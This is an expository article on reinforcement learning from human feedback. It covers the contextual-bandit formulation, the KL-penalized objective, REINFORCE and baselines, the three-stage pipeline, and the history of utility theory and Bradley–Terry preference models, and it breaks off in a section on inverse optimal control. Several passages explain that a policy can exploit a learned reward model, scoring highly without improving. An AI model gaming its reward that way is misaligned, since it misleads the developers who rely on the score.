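# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: origins, formulation and algorithms

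## What reinforcement learning from human feedback is and how the problem is set up

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a machine-learning system on people's judgements of its behaviour. People compare samples of the system's output and pick the better one. A separate model learns to predict their choices and gives outputs a score, and further training then shifts the system towards outputs that score well. Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and video games, and began applying it to language models in 2019. It became famous with ChatGPT, because OpenAI's launch announcement named it as the training method. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) places it within post-training, the methods that developers apply to a language model after it has learned to predict text from a very large corpus.

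Reinforcement learning from human feedback is useful because people can recognize many things they cannot specify. Most readers can tell a good summary from a poor one, or a good poem from doggerel, but they could not write a formula that does the same. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which they saw no obvious formula. They also give the example of a robot scrambling an egg. The formula would have to use the robot's sensor readings, and it is unclear what combination of readings amounts to a scrambled egg. Training on a rough formula instead often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what the person wanted. The same problem arises with text. ROUGE, a standard automatic measure of summaries, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference version.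 Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, cite several critics who found that ROUGE tracks human judgement poorly.

People can sometimes show a system what to do, but Christiano and colleagues point out that a person can't easily demonstrate a movement for a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human one. For text, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. Scoring answers, for instance out of ten, is also difficult. In early experiments, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores. Comparisons therefore became the usual form of feedback. Reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands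 of hours of experience, and it is impractical for a person to judge all of it, so a learned score replaces the rater during most of the training.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Lambert introduces the terms with a thermostat that has to learn, by trial and error, to keep a room at 70°F. The *state* $s_t$ is the situation at time step $t$, here the temperature of the room. The *action* $a_t$ is turning the heater on or off. The *reward* $r(s_t, a_t)$ is a number given at each step, here 1 if the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The *policy* $\pi$ gives each possible action a probability in each state. At the start it is more or less random, and the temperature swings wildly. Training might eventually reach a sensible policy, which puts all the probability on "on" below 70°F and all of it on "off" otherwise. The policy doesn't control how fast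 the room warms or cools, which depends on physics. The full record of states and actions over a run, such as one evening, is a *trajectory*, $\tau$.

The *return* is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, usually with *discounting*, which multiplies a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. If the room takes two steps to warm up and then stays comfortable for three, the rewards are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. The return is 3 without discounting and $0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66$, or about 2.2, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Discounting makes early comfort worth more than late comfort, and it keeps the sum finite when a task never ends.

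The same policy won't produce the same trajectory every evening, since someone may open a window and the policy itself may involve chance. The quantity to maximize is therefore an average, the *expected return*:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_{T-1} \,\big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the number of steps, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over trajectories, each weighted by its probability under the policy and the environment.

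### What changes for a language model

A language model already is a policy. It gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, as Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, write it:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} \pi(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

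where $m$ is the number of tokens and $y_{<j}$ stands for the tokens before the $j$-th.

In the usual RLHF setup, the prompt is the state and the entire response is a single action. The episode ends once the reward model scores the response. The next prompt comes from a dataset and does not depend on what the model just wrote, whereas the thermostat's next temperature depends on the heater. Researchers call a problem in which an agent sees a context, takes one action and receives a reward a *contextual bandit*, after the slot machine known as the one-armed bandit. With only one step, there are no later rewards to add or discount, so the sum above reduces to the average score of a response, $\mathbb{E}[r(x, y)]$.

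| | Standard reinforcement learning | RLHF on a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | Usually random | An already capable language model |
| State | The situation at each step | The prompt |
| Action | One move | The whole response |
| After the action | A new state that depends on the action | The end; the next prompt comes from a dataset |
| Reward | A fixed part of the environment, often one number per step | One score per response, from a learned model |
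| Discount factor | Usually below 1 | 1 |

A learned reward gives the designer control over what the system learns, but the score is now only a prediction of what people would say, and it can be wrong. These two rows of the table matter more than the others.

The starting policy matters because this bandit has an arm for every possible response. Ziegler and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and, in one set of tasks, continuations of 24 tokens, which makes roughly $10^{113}$ possible responses. Trial and error from a random start would almost certainly never find a readable sentence. A pretrained language model already concentrates its probability on a tiny fraction of the possible responses, so training only has to choose among plausible texts.

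### Tokens or whole responses

The same training can also be described at the token level. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, formalize this as a Markov decision process, the standard model of a multi-step problem in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. The reward model still scores only finished responses. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), for example, every reward before the final token is zero.

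With $\gamma = 1$, both descriptions give the same total to the same response. Any other value would make the total depend on the response's length as well as its score. For example, at $\gamma = 0.99$, the score of a 200-token answer would be reduced to about 14 percent of its value at the first token, regardless of the answer's quality.

The response-level and token-level views differ in how they assign credit. Suppose a response has nine good sentences and one false one, and gets a low score. At the response level, every token shares the blame equally. An algorithm that works at the token level can instead estimate, partway through, how well the text is likely to score, and assign the blame to the tokens where that estimate drops. The estimate may be wrong, though, in which case the wrong tokens are blamed.

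Researchers have mixed the two formulations in practice. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe their environment as a bandit but apply part of the reward at each token. Rafailov and colleagues see a contradiction in learning a reward for whole responses and then optimizing token by token. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue for dropping the token-level formulation entirely, because unfinished text receives no real reward. Treating the full response as one action simplified their training without hurting performance.

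That is decent evidence for single answers to single prompts, but weaker evidence for systems that search the web, run code and act on the results, because their environment responds between actions. Lambert expects that discounting may become relevant again for these systems.

### The objective and the KL penalty

Maximizing the average score alone tends to go badly. The reward model has seen only a limited range of text, and a policy that moves far outside this range can collect high scores for responses no person would like. The standard objective therefore subtracts a charge for moving away from the starting point:

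$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\, r_\phi(x, y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the adjustable parameters of the policy $\pi_\theta$, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of prompts from which training draws $x$. The policy generates the response $y$, and $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$ is its whole distribution over possible responses to $x$. The reward model $r_\phi$ scores the pair $(x, y)$, and its parameters $\phi$ stay fixed while $\theta$ changes. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and $\beta$ sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

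For a given prompt the divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Take a prompt with only two possible responses, A and B. The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and training has moved the policy to 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = 0.8 \log\frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2 \log\frac{0.2}{0.5} = 0.8 \times 0.470 + 0.2 \times (-0.916) \approx 0.19$$

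The unit is the nat, because the logarithm is the natural one. Had the policy not moved at all, both logarithms would be zero and so would the divergence. KL divergence is not a true distance, even though people often call it one: with the two distributions swapped, the same example gives 0.22. (The names for the two directions are no help. Lambert calls the version in the objective the reverse KL, while Zeng and colleagues label the same formula forward.)

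Now let the reward model give A a score of 1 and B a score of 0. The value of the objective depends on how far the policy moves and on $\beta$:

| Policy (A/B) | Average score | KL in nats | Objective at β = 0.1 | at β = 1 | at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 80/20 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| 99/1 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.35 | −0.28 |

When $\beta$ is small, the policy that almost always chooses A scores highest. At $\beta = 1$ the 80/20 policy is the best of the three, and at $\beta = 2$ even the 80/20 policy's penalty exceeds its gain in reward. The objective also has an exact solution, which is important for training without a separate reward model.

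With $10^{113}$ possible responses nobody can compute the sum over $y$. Training estimates it from samples instead. Each sampled response gets a modified reward, in the form that Ziegler and colleagues used:

$$R(x, y) = r_\phi(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

In the example, A receives a penalty of $0.47\beta$ and B receives a bonus of $0.92\beta$, and the average penalty over many samples is again $0.19\beta$. Since the probability of a response is a product over tokens, its logarithm is a sum, so the penalty splits into one term per token. Ouyang and colleagues apply this part of the reward at every token.

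In one experiment with 24-token continuations, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a divergence of 8 nats from the reference policy, or a third of a nat per token. A typical response from such a policy is about 3,000 times more probable than it was under the reference policy. They also found that runs with the same $\beta$ could end up at quite different divergences, so in some experiments they set a target divergence and adjusted $\beta$ during training to meet it.

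Stiennon and colleagues note that, besides keeping the policy where the reward model is reliable, the penalty deters it from collapsing onto a single kind of answer. In Ziegler and colleagues' work, raters judged only the style of a continuation, so the task also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still use the penalty in 2026, though many developers switch it off when an automatic check, such as whether a mathematics answer is correct, supplies the reward.

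### The policy gradient

The objective defines what a good policy is. Finding one takes a rule for changing $\theta$, and ordinary calculus runs into a difficulty here, because the policy picks discrete tokens and there is no smooth path from the score back through these choices. Policy-gradient methods get round this by working on the probabilities. For one prompt the objective is $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) R(x, y)$. Using the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, its gradient becomes an average over responses sampled from the policy:

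$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, R(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction in which to change the parameters to make response $y$ more likely. The reward $R(x, y)$ scales the change, and a negative reward reverses its direction. In practice, the algorithm samples a prompt, samples a response, scores it, takes a small step, and repeats. Ronald Williams published this rule in 1992 under the name REINFORCE.

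(A careful reader may object that $R$ itself depends on $\theta$ through the KL charge, so the derivative should have another term. It does, but the term averages to zero. Probabilities always sum to one, so the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ under the policy is the gradient of a constant.)

In this raw form the rule is very noisy. Suppose responses A and B are again equally likely and score 10 and 9, ignoring the KL penalty. Both scores are positive, so the update makes whichever response is sampled more likely. With a single parameter that raises A's probability and lowers B's, sampling A gives a push of $+5$ and sampling B a push of $-4.5$. The average push, $+0.25$, is in the right direction, but individual pushes are much larger and vary in sign.

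Subtracting a *baseline*, an estimate of the expected score for this prompt, reduces this noise. With a baseline of 9.5, A scores half a point above expectation and B half a point below. Sampling A changes the parameter by $+0.25$, and so does sampling B, because making B less likely makes A more likely. The average update is unchanged, and the noise is gone. Some noise remains in real problems, but any baseline that does not depend on the sampled response leaves the average gradient unchanged, for the same reason that the extra KL term vanishes.

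The score minus the baseline is the *advantage*, which measures how much better a response did than expected. Much of the difference between RLHF algorithms is in how they estimate it. The baseline can be a running average of past scores, the average score of other responses to the same prompt, or a prediction from another neural network. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm used in the best-known early systems, uses a neural network's prediction and also limits the size of each update.

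Ahmadian and colleagues compared a basic policy gradient with PPO on Llama and Pythia language models and found that the basic method's win rate was higher by 3.2 to 20.3 percent. They argue that PPO's safeguards were developed for policies that started from scratch, which a bad update could wreck. A capable language model already puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, and its updates are fairly stable without those safeguards.

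### The three stages

The objective requires a reference policy and a reward model, which the standard procedure produces in turn. Ouyang and colleagues described the version that later work copied. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write example responses to prompts and the model learns to imitate them. The resulting model is both the starting policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Next, raters compare several responses to the same prompt, and the developers fit a reward model to these preferences. They usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Zeng and colleagues illustrate the two kinds of data with a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The demonstration is a polite apology with a new deadline, and the comparison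 pairs it with a reply saying that the student was busy and the professor will have to cope. In the last stage, policy optimization, the model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a policy-gradient method adjusts the model's parameters. This stage doesn't require raters, but developers can repeat the last two stages with new comparisons of the improved policy's responses, so that the reward model learns to score the kind of text the policy now produces.

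## How utility theory and paired comparisons turned choices into numbers

RLHF relies on assumptions about how people choose to turn raters' choices into a reward model's scores. These assumptions come from two older lines of work. Philosophers and economists asked when a numerical scale can represent a person's preferences. Psychologists and statisticians worked out how to estimate such a scale from comparisons, even when people contradict themselves.

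### Measuring what people want

In 1662 Antoine Arnauld and Pierre Nicole, two theologians of the Port-Royal abbey in France, published a logic textbook that ends with a chapter on judging the future. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Port Royal Logic*, they thought people commonly make too much of great harms and benefits that are very unlikely. In one of their examples, a lottery ticket costs one crown and may win 20,000, but losing may be 30,000 times more probable than winning. On those figures the ticket is worth about two-thirds of a crown, less than its price. Hacking, in *The art of thinking (1662)* (2006), suggests that the book's closing pages were the first to use the word "probability" for something measurable.

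The lottery sum assumes that a crown is worth the same to everyone. Daniel Bernoulli disputed this in 1738 with an example retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. A rich man can sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000, but a pauper can't. A person should therefore weight the money's *utility*, meaning its worth to that person, by the probability of winning it.

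Jeremy Bentham took utility to be pleasure. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, he wrote that the value of a pleasure to one person depends on its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time. Jevons applied the same list to economics in *The theory of political economy*. But nobody had an instrument to measure these quantities, and it isn't obvious that different goods have a correct exchange rate. There may be no answer to whether an ascetic monk's life contains more good than a happy libertine's.

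In an essay written in 1926, Frank Ramsey proposed to measure desires by the gambles a person would accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the method with holidays. Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. An experimenter offers this person either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and varies the odds until the person doesn't mind which. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then setting Amsterdam's utility at 0 and Cardiff's at 1 puts Bangkok's at 0.75. Bets measure beliefs too, since someone who would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails presumably considers heads more likely. The method needs no theory of pleasure, because utility here only summarizes what a person prefers.

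### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved exactly when such a summary exists. Write $A \preceq B$ when a person likes $B$ at least as much as $A$, where both may be lotteries. Their four axioms are:

- *Completeness*: for any $A$ and $B$, either $A \preceq B$ or $B \preceq A$.
- *Transitivity*: if $A \preceq B$ and $B \preceq C$, then $A \preceq C$.
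- *Continuity*: if $A \preceq B \preceq C$, the person is indifferent between $B$ and some lottery over $A$ and $C$.
- *Independence*: if $A \preceq B$, then replacing $A$ with $B$ inside a lottery, and leaving the rest of the lottery alone, never makes it worse.

A person's preferences satisfy all four conditions if and only if there is a function $u$ such that the person always favours the lottery with the higher expected utility, $\sum_k p_k\, u(o_k)$, where outcome $o_k$ has probability $p_k$. The function is unique except for its scale and origin, so any $a\,u + b$ with $a > 0$ represents the same preferences. The holidays could therefore also have utilities of 1, 4 and 5, but the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities are fixed.

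Those gaps matter as soon as there is risk. Suppose a walker puts the chance of rain at 0.6 and must decide whether to carry an umbrella. If being wet is worth 0, dry with an umbrella 5, and dry without one 10, then taking the umbrella is worth 5 and leaving it is worth 4. If the values are instead 2, 4 and 8, the order is the same, but leaving the umbrella is now worth 4.4 and taking it 4. The gaps matter in RLHF too, because its objective is an average. A policy is in effect a lottery over responses, and the size of the score gaps determines which lottery training favours. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert describes the theorem as the result the field relies on to justify fitting a single score.

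The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. Someone who likes $B$ at least as much as $A$, and $C$ at least as much as $B$, yet strictly prefers $A$ to $C$, will trade $A$ for $B$, trade $B$ for $C$, and then pay to get $A$ back. Independence is more disputed, largely because of an example from the French economist Maurice Allais. Many people would rather have \$2,400 for certain than a 33 percent chance of \$2,500, a 66 percent chance of \$2,400 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. The same people would often rather have a 33 percent chance of \$2,500 than a 34 percent chance of \$2,400. The second choice is the first with a 66 percent chance of \$2,400 removed from both options, so independence requires the same preference in both. People who switch place extra value on certainty, and no expected utility over those sums of money can represent their choices. An average score likewise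 does not reward reliability itself, so a developer who wants a chatbot never to give a disastrous answer has to make sure that such answers score very low.

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed starting from purchases instead of states of mind, an approach that became known as *revealed preference*. A shopper who buys one basket of goods when another was affordable has revealed a preference for the first. Consistency requires only that this shopper never buy the second basket when the first is affordable. RLHF takes the same approach to preference data, using a rater's clicks instead of purchases.

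### Scores from inconsistent comparisons

RLHF raters, though, compare two finished responses rather than lotteries. A single choice shows which response the rater prefers, but not by how much. Psychologists found that they could estimate the size of that gap from how consistently people choose. If people choose A over B almost every time, the two are probably far apart, and if they split evenly, the two are close.

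Louis Thurstone turned this into a measurement in 1927 with the law of comparative judgment. He worked in psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli, but also had students judge which of two crimes was more serious. In his model, each item $i$ has a true strength $\lambda_i$, but a person perceives $\lambda_i + \varepsilon_i$, where $\varepsilon_i$ is random noise that varies from one occasion to the next. The person picks whichever item seems stronger. Thurstone assumed that the noise follows a normal distribution.

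Ernst Zermelo approached the problem from chess, where a tournament table has to rank players who may not all have met equally often. Zermelo's paper of 1929 gives each player a positive strength $\pi_i$ and sets

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

so that a player three times as strong as an opponent should win three games in four. The paper attracted little notice. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered the model independently in 1952 and gave it its name, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, recount. The Elo ratings that chess players use today descend from the same idea.

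R. Duncan Luce extended the rule to choices among more than two options in 1959. Luce's *choice axiom* states that the odds between two options stay the same regardless of which other options are available. This implies that a person chooses $i$ from a set $S$ with probability $\pi_i / \sum_{k \in S} \pi_k$, which reduces to the Bradley–Terry model when there are two options. In the 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden made the rule a practical tool in economics by interpreting the randomness differently. Thurstone had attributed it to the person's perception. In McFadden's *random utility* models, a commuter may know which option is best, and the random term represents everything about the commuter that the analyst cannot observe. RLHF data contain both kinds of randomness, since the same rater may waver and different raters have tastes that the dataset doesn't record.

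### Deriving the logistic form

Zermelo's formula and Thurstone's picture meet if the noise has a particular shape. Let responses A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, and let a rater perceive $r_A + \varepsilon_A$ and $r_B + \varepsilon_B$. Suppose the two noise terms are independent and each follows the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value below $x$ is $\exp(-e^{-x})$. The rater picks A when $\varepsilon_B < \varepsilon_A + \Delta$, where $\Delta = r_A - r_B$. For a given value $x$ of $\varepsilon_A$, this has probability $\exp(-e^{-(x+\Delta)})$. Averaging over $\varepsilon_A$, whose density is $e^{-x}\exp(-e^{-x})$, gives

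$$P(A \succ B) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \exp\!\big(-e^{-(x+\Delta)}\big)\, e^{-x} \exp\!\big(-e^{-x}\big)\, dx$$

where $A \succ B$ means that the rater prefers A. Substituting $z = e^{-x}$ makes the integral elementary:

$$P(A \succ B) = \int_0^\infty e^{-z(1 + e^{-\Delta})}\, dz = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Setting $\pi = e^{r}$ recovers Zermelo's formula.

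Gumbel noise has a loose psychological justification. If an impression is the strongest of many small stimuli, it often follows a Gumbel distribution, whereas an average of them would follow a normal distribution. The choice between the two distributions rarely matters much. *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) cites a finding by the statistician Hal Stern that supports this, and a small example shows the same.

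Suppose raters prefer A to B 73 percent of the time, and B to C 73 percent of the time. The logistic function equals 0.73 at about 1, so each score gap is about 1. The gap between A and C is then about 2, and $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$, so raters should prefer A to C about 88 percent of the time. Odds give the same answer, because under the Bradley–Terry model they multiply along a chain, and two steps at 2.7 to 1 give about 7.3 to 1. Thurstone's model, which assumes normal noise, gives 89 percent. The two models differ noticeably only at the extremes. For items four such steps apart, the weaker one has a 1.8 percent chance of being preferred under Bradley–Terry and 0.7 percent under Thurstone's model.

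### Fitting the scores

In practice the scores are unknown and have to come from the data. The standard method, maximum likelihood, picks the scores that make the observed choices most probable. If comparison $i$ had winner $w_i$ and loser $l_i$, and the $n$ comparisons are independent, the quantity to maximize is

$$\ell(r) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r_{w_i} - r_{l_i}\big)$$

For 100 comparisons in which A beat B 73 times, this becomes $73 \log \sigma(\Delta) + 27 \log \sigma(-\Delta)$. It equals −69.3 when the gap is 0, −58.3 when it is 1, and −66.7 when it is 2. The derivative is $73 - 100\,\sigma(\Delta)$, so the maximum lies where the predicted number of wins equals the actual number, at a gap of 0.99. With many items the same condition holds for each of them, and Zermelo solved the resulting equations by repeating one update until the numbers settled:

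$$\pi_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i}{\sum_{j \ne i} m_{ij} / (\pi_i + \pi_j)}$$

where $w_i$ is now the number of wins for item $i$ and $m_{ij}$ the number of times $i$ met $j$. Mathematicians still study this procedure and faster variants of it, as in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026).

The method gives no finite score to a player who never loses, because raising that player's score always makes the record more probable. More games usually solve this problem in chess, but it would be the normal case in RLHF, where two given responses may be compared only once. A reward model avoids it by computing scores from features of the text, so a comparison between two responses also affects the scores of similar responses. Liu, Shi and Sun show that when the score is a weighted sum of features, fitting the model is ordinary logistic regression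 on the differences between the two responses' features.

The likelihood depends only on differences between scores. If A, B and C score 2, 1 and 0, then scores of 102, 101 and 100 fit the data equally well. Since raters compare responses to the same prompt, each prompt can have its own constant, so $r(x,y) + c(x)$ fits as well as $r(x,y)$ for any function $c$. This does not harm training, because adding $c(x)$ changes the objective by the same amount for every policy. But reading the scores as grades can be misleading, because a response that scores 3 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response that scores 1 on another.

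Adding the same constant to every Bradley–Terry score leaves the predictions unchanged, but rescaling the scores changes them. Doubling every score would turn a predicted 73 percent into 88. The noise in people's choices sets the unit, so the difference between two scores measures how reliably people choose one thing over the other, which can differ from how much they care. Nearly every rater will prefer \$11 to \$10, so the difference between their scores is very large, although a dollar matters little. Likewise, a spelling mistake that everyone notices can lower a response's score more than an error in medical advice that most raters miss. A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility would rank those two faults the other way round, since it comes from the risks a person would take to avoid them.

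### Where people depart from the model

Luce's axiom, usually called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, soon met an objection from the economist Gérard Debreu. In 1960 he imagined someone choosing between a recording of Debussy and two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony. The familiar version of the example uses buses. Half the commuters in a town drive and half take a blue bus, and the company then adds a red bus that is otherwise identical. Because commuters are indifferent between the buses, and drivers and bus riders were equally numerous, Luce's rule gives each of the three options one third. It therefore predicts that a third of the drivers will switch to the bus, whereas in reality the two buses would presumably share the old bus riders. The error comes from assuming that the noise terms are independent, when a commuter who dislikes one bus probably dislikes the other.

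The flaw in the three-bus example can also appear across pairs, even though a rater sees only two responses at a time. In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert prints two poems about an optimistic goldfish, one by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one by GPT-4o, and asks which is better. Suppose raters split evenly between them, and one poem contains a misspelling. If the misspelling is corrected, perhaps 95 percent of raters will prefer the corrected version to the original, which is odds of 19 to 1. Since the original is level with the other poem, the model predicts that the corrected version will also beat the other poem 95 percent of the time. That prediction is absurd, because people who liked the other poem won't change their minds over one word.

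Amos Tversky showed in 1969 that some people's choices form cycles, in which they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. He offered a series of gambles, from a 7 in 24 chance of \$5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of \$4.00. People took the larger prize when they compared neighbouring gambles, whose chances looked much alike, but took the better chance when they compared the two ends of the series, where the difference in probability was plain. Tversky had picked participants who showed signs of doing this, so the experiment proves that such cycles exist but provides little evidence of how common they are. Raters could produce similar cycles if they judged one pair of answers on accuracy and the next on tone. The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent a cycle. If each preference in a three-way cycle holds 70 percent of the time, all three options have the same number of wins and receive the same score,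 so the model predicts 50 percent for every pair.

In 1973 Amartya Sen objected to treating choices as preferences. On the revealed-preference view, completeness is trivially true, because a person who must choose will choose something. A rater with no opinion still has to pick an option if the form doesn't allow ties, and the dataset records that choice like any other. Paid raters also work from written instructions. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, ask whether such raters follow the instructions or their own values, and the data don't show which. The visual layout of the options also influences which one people pick. The economist Albert Hirschman added that people have preferences about their preferences, as when a smoker wishes not to want a cigarette, so a record of choices may capture the wrong preferences.

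Preferences also change, both over years and within an afternoon. The likelihood treats a rater's judgements as independent, even when the rater makes hundreds in a day, and training may use a label long after the rater's preference has changed. Pooling many raters' judgements also brings in disagreement, and Arrow's theorem limits how well any voting rule can combine conflicting preferences.

### Whether a useful approximation is enough

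Defenders of the Bradley–Terry model can grant nearly all of this. They can reply that the model was never a theory of the mind and only needs to predict comparisons well enough to be useful. Elo ratings work even though chess players don't have a fixed strength either. The method has succeeded by the standard RLHF practitioners use. Lambert observes that they judge their methods by how well the trained model performs at particular skills, and don't check its calibration to particular values.

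In the studies Lambert and colleagues cite, reward models agreed with people roughly 60 to 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. No model could reach 100 percent, because raters also disagree with one another.

The defence works better for ranking than for training. A prediction counts as correct if the better response scores higher by any margin, whereas policy optimization uses the size of the margin. Chess ratings are a poor guide to training because a player can raise one only by winning games, while an RLHF policy can raise its score without improving, which is why the objective includes a KL penalty. Lambert calls this an objective mismatch because developers train the reward model to classify preferences accurately but want it to produce a good policy.

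### Costs, rewards and preferences

Lambert and colleagues trace these problems to three ideas that RLHF treats as interchangeable. *Cost* comes from control engineering, where it is typically a physical quantity, such as the energy a machine uses during a task. Engineers can measure it and often calculate the best achievable value. *Reward* comes from psychology, where Edward Thorndike and B. F. Skinner studied how animals repeat behaviour that brings good results. In reinforcement learning it became a number to maximize. A *preference* is a person's comparative judgement, and it depends on the person, the moment and the alternatives offered.

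Something is lost at each step from costs to rewards to preferences. A cost has a meaning outside the algorithm, whereas a reward is whatever number the designer supplies. Both are still supposed to assign the same number to the same action in the same state every time, and the classical guarantees of reinforcement learning depend on this. Those guarantees build on the Bellman equation, which computes the value of a state from its immediate reward and the values of the states that may follow, in an environment whose rules don't change. Human preferences drift, so replacing the reward with a model of preferences gives up that stability. It also gives up any known optimum, because nobody can say what the most preferred possible answer to a question is, whereas an engineer can say what minimum energy use would be. Lambert says in the lecture that RLHF kept the optimization methods without inheriting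 the guarantees.

Lambert also lists reasons why "essentially none" of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms hold in RLHF, but this goes a little too far. One of the reasons is that preferences have many dimensions, which a reward model reduces to one number. The theorem allows for that. Someone who cares about both honesty and tone still has a utility function, provided the trade-offs between them are consistent. Intransitive choices do violate an axiom, and so do choices that change when the same options are framed differently. Changes in preferences over time are a problem mainly for a developer who pools judgements from different times as though they expressed one fixed set of preferences.

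Lambert and colleagues find it odd that the RLHF literature rarely mentions inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from an agent's behaviour and is closely related to fitting a reward model. They attribute this neglect to RLHF having developed through engineering.

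## Inverse optimal control and TAMER: learning a goal from a person

Engineers were inferring goals from behaviour decades before anyone fitted a reward model. Their usual problem ran the other way. In *optimal control*, an engineer writes down a cost, such as fuel used plus distance from a target, and looks for the behaviour that minimizes it. In the 1950s Richard Bellman reduced such problems to one equation, given here with rewards instead of costs:

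$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \,\Big]$$

The *value* $V(s)$ is the highest expected return from state $s$, and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. In words, the value of a state is the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state, for the action that makes this sum largest. Suppose a driver at a junction can reach a bridge in 4 minutes or a roundabout in 7, and the quickest way home takes another 10 minutes from the bridge or 5 from the roundabout. Going by the roundabout is faster, at 12 minutes against 14, and the driver can work this out without listing every route through the town.

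### From behaviour back to its cost

In the memorandum *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, Bellman and Kalaba (1963) took the optimal policy as given, asked which criterion would lead to it, and solved some simple cases. A year later, in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) gave a complete answer for linear systems with a single control variable and costs that grow with the square of the error and the effort.

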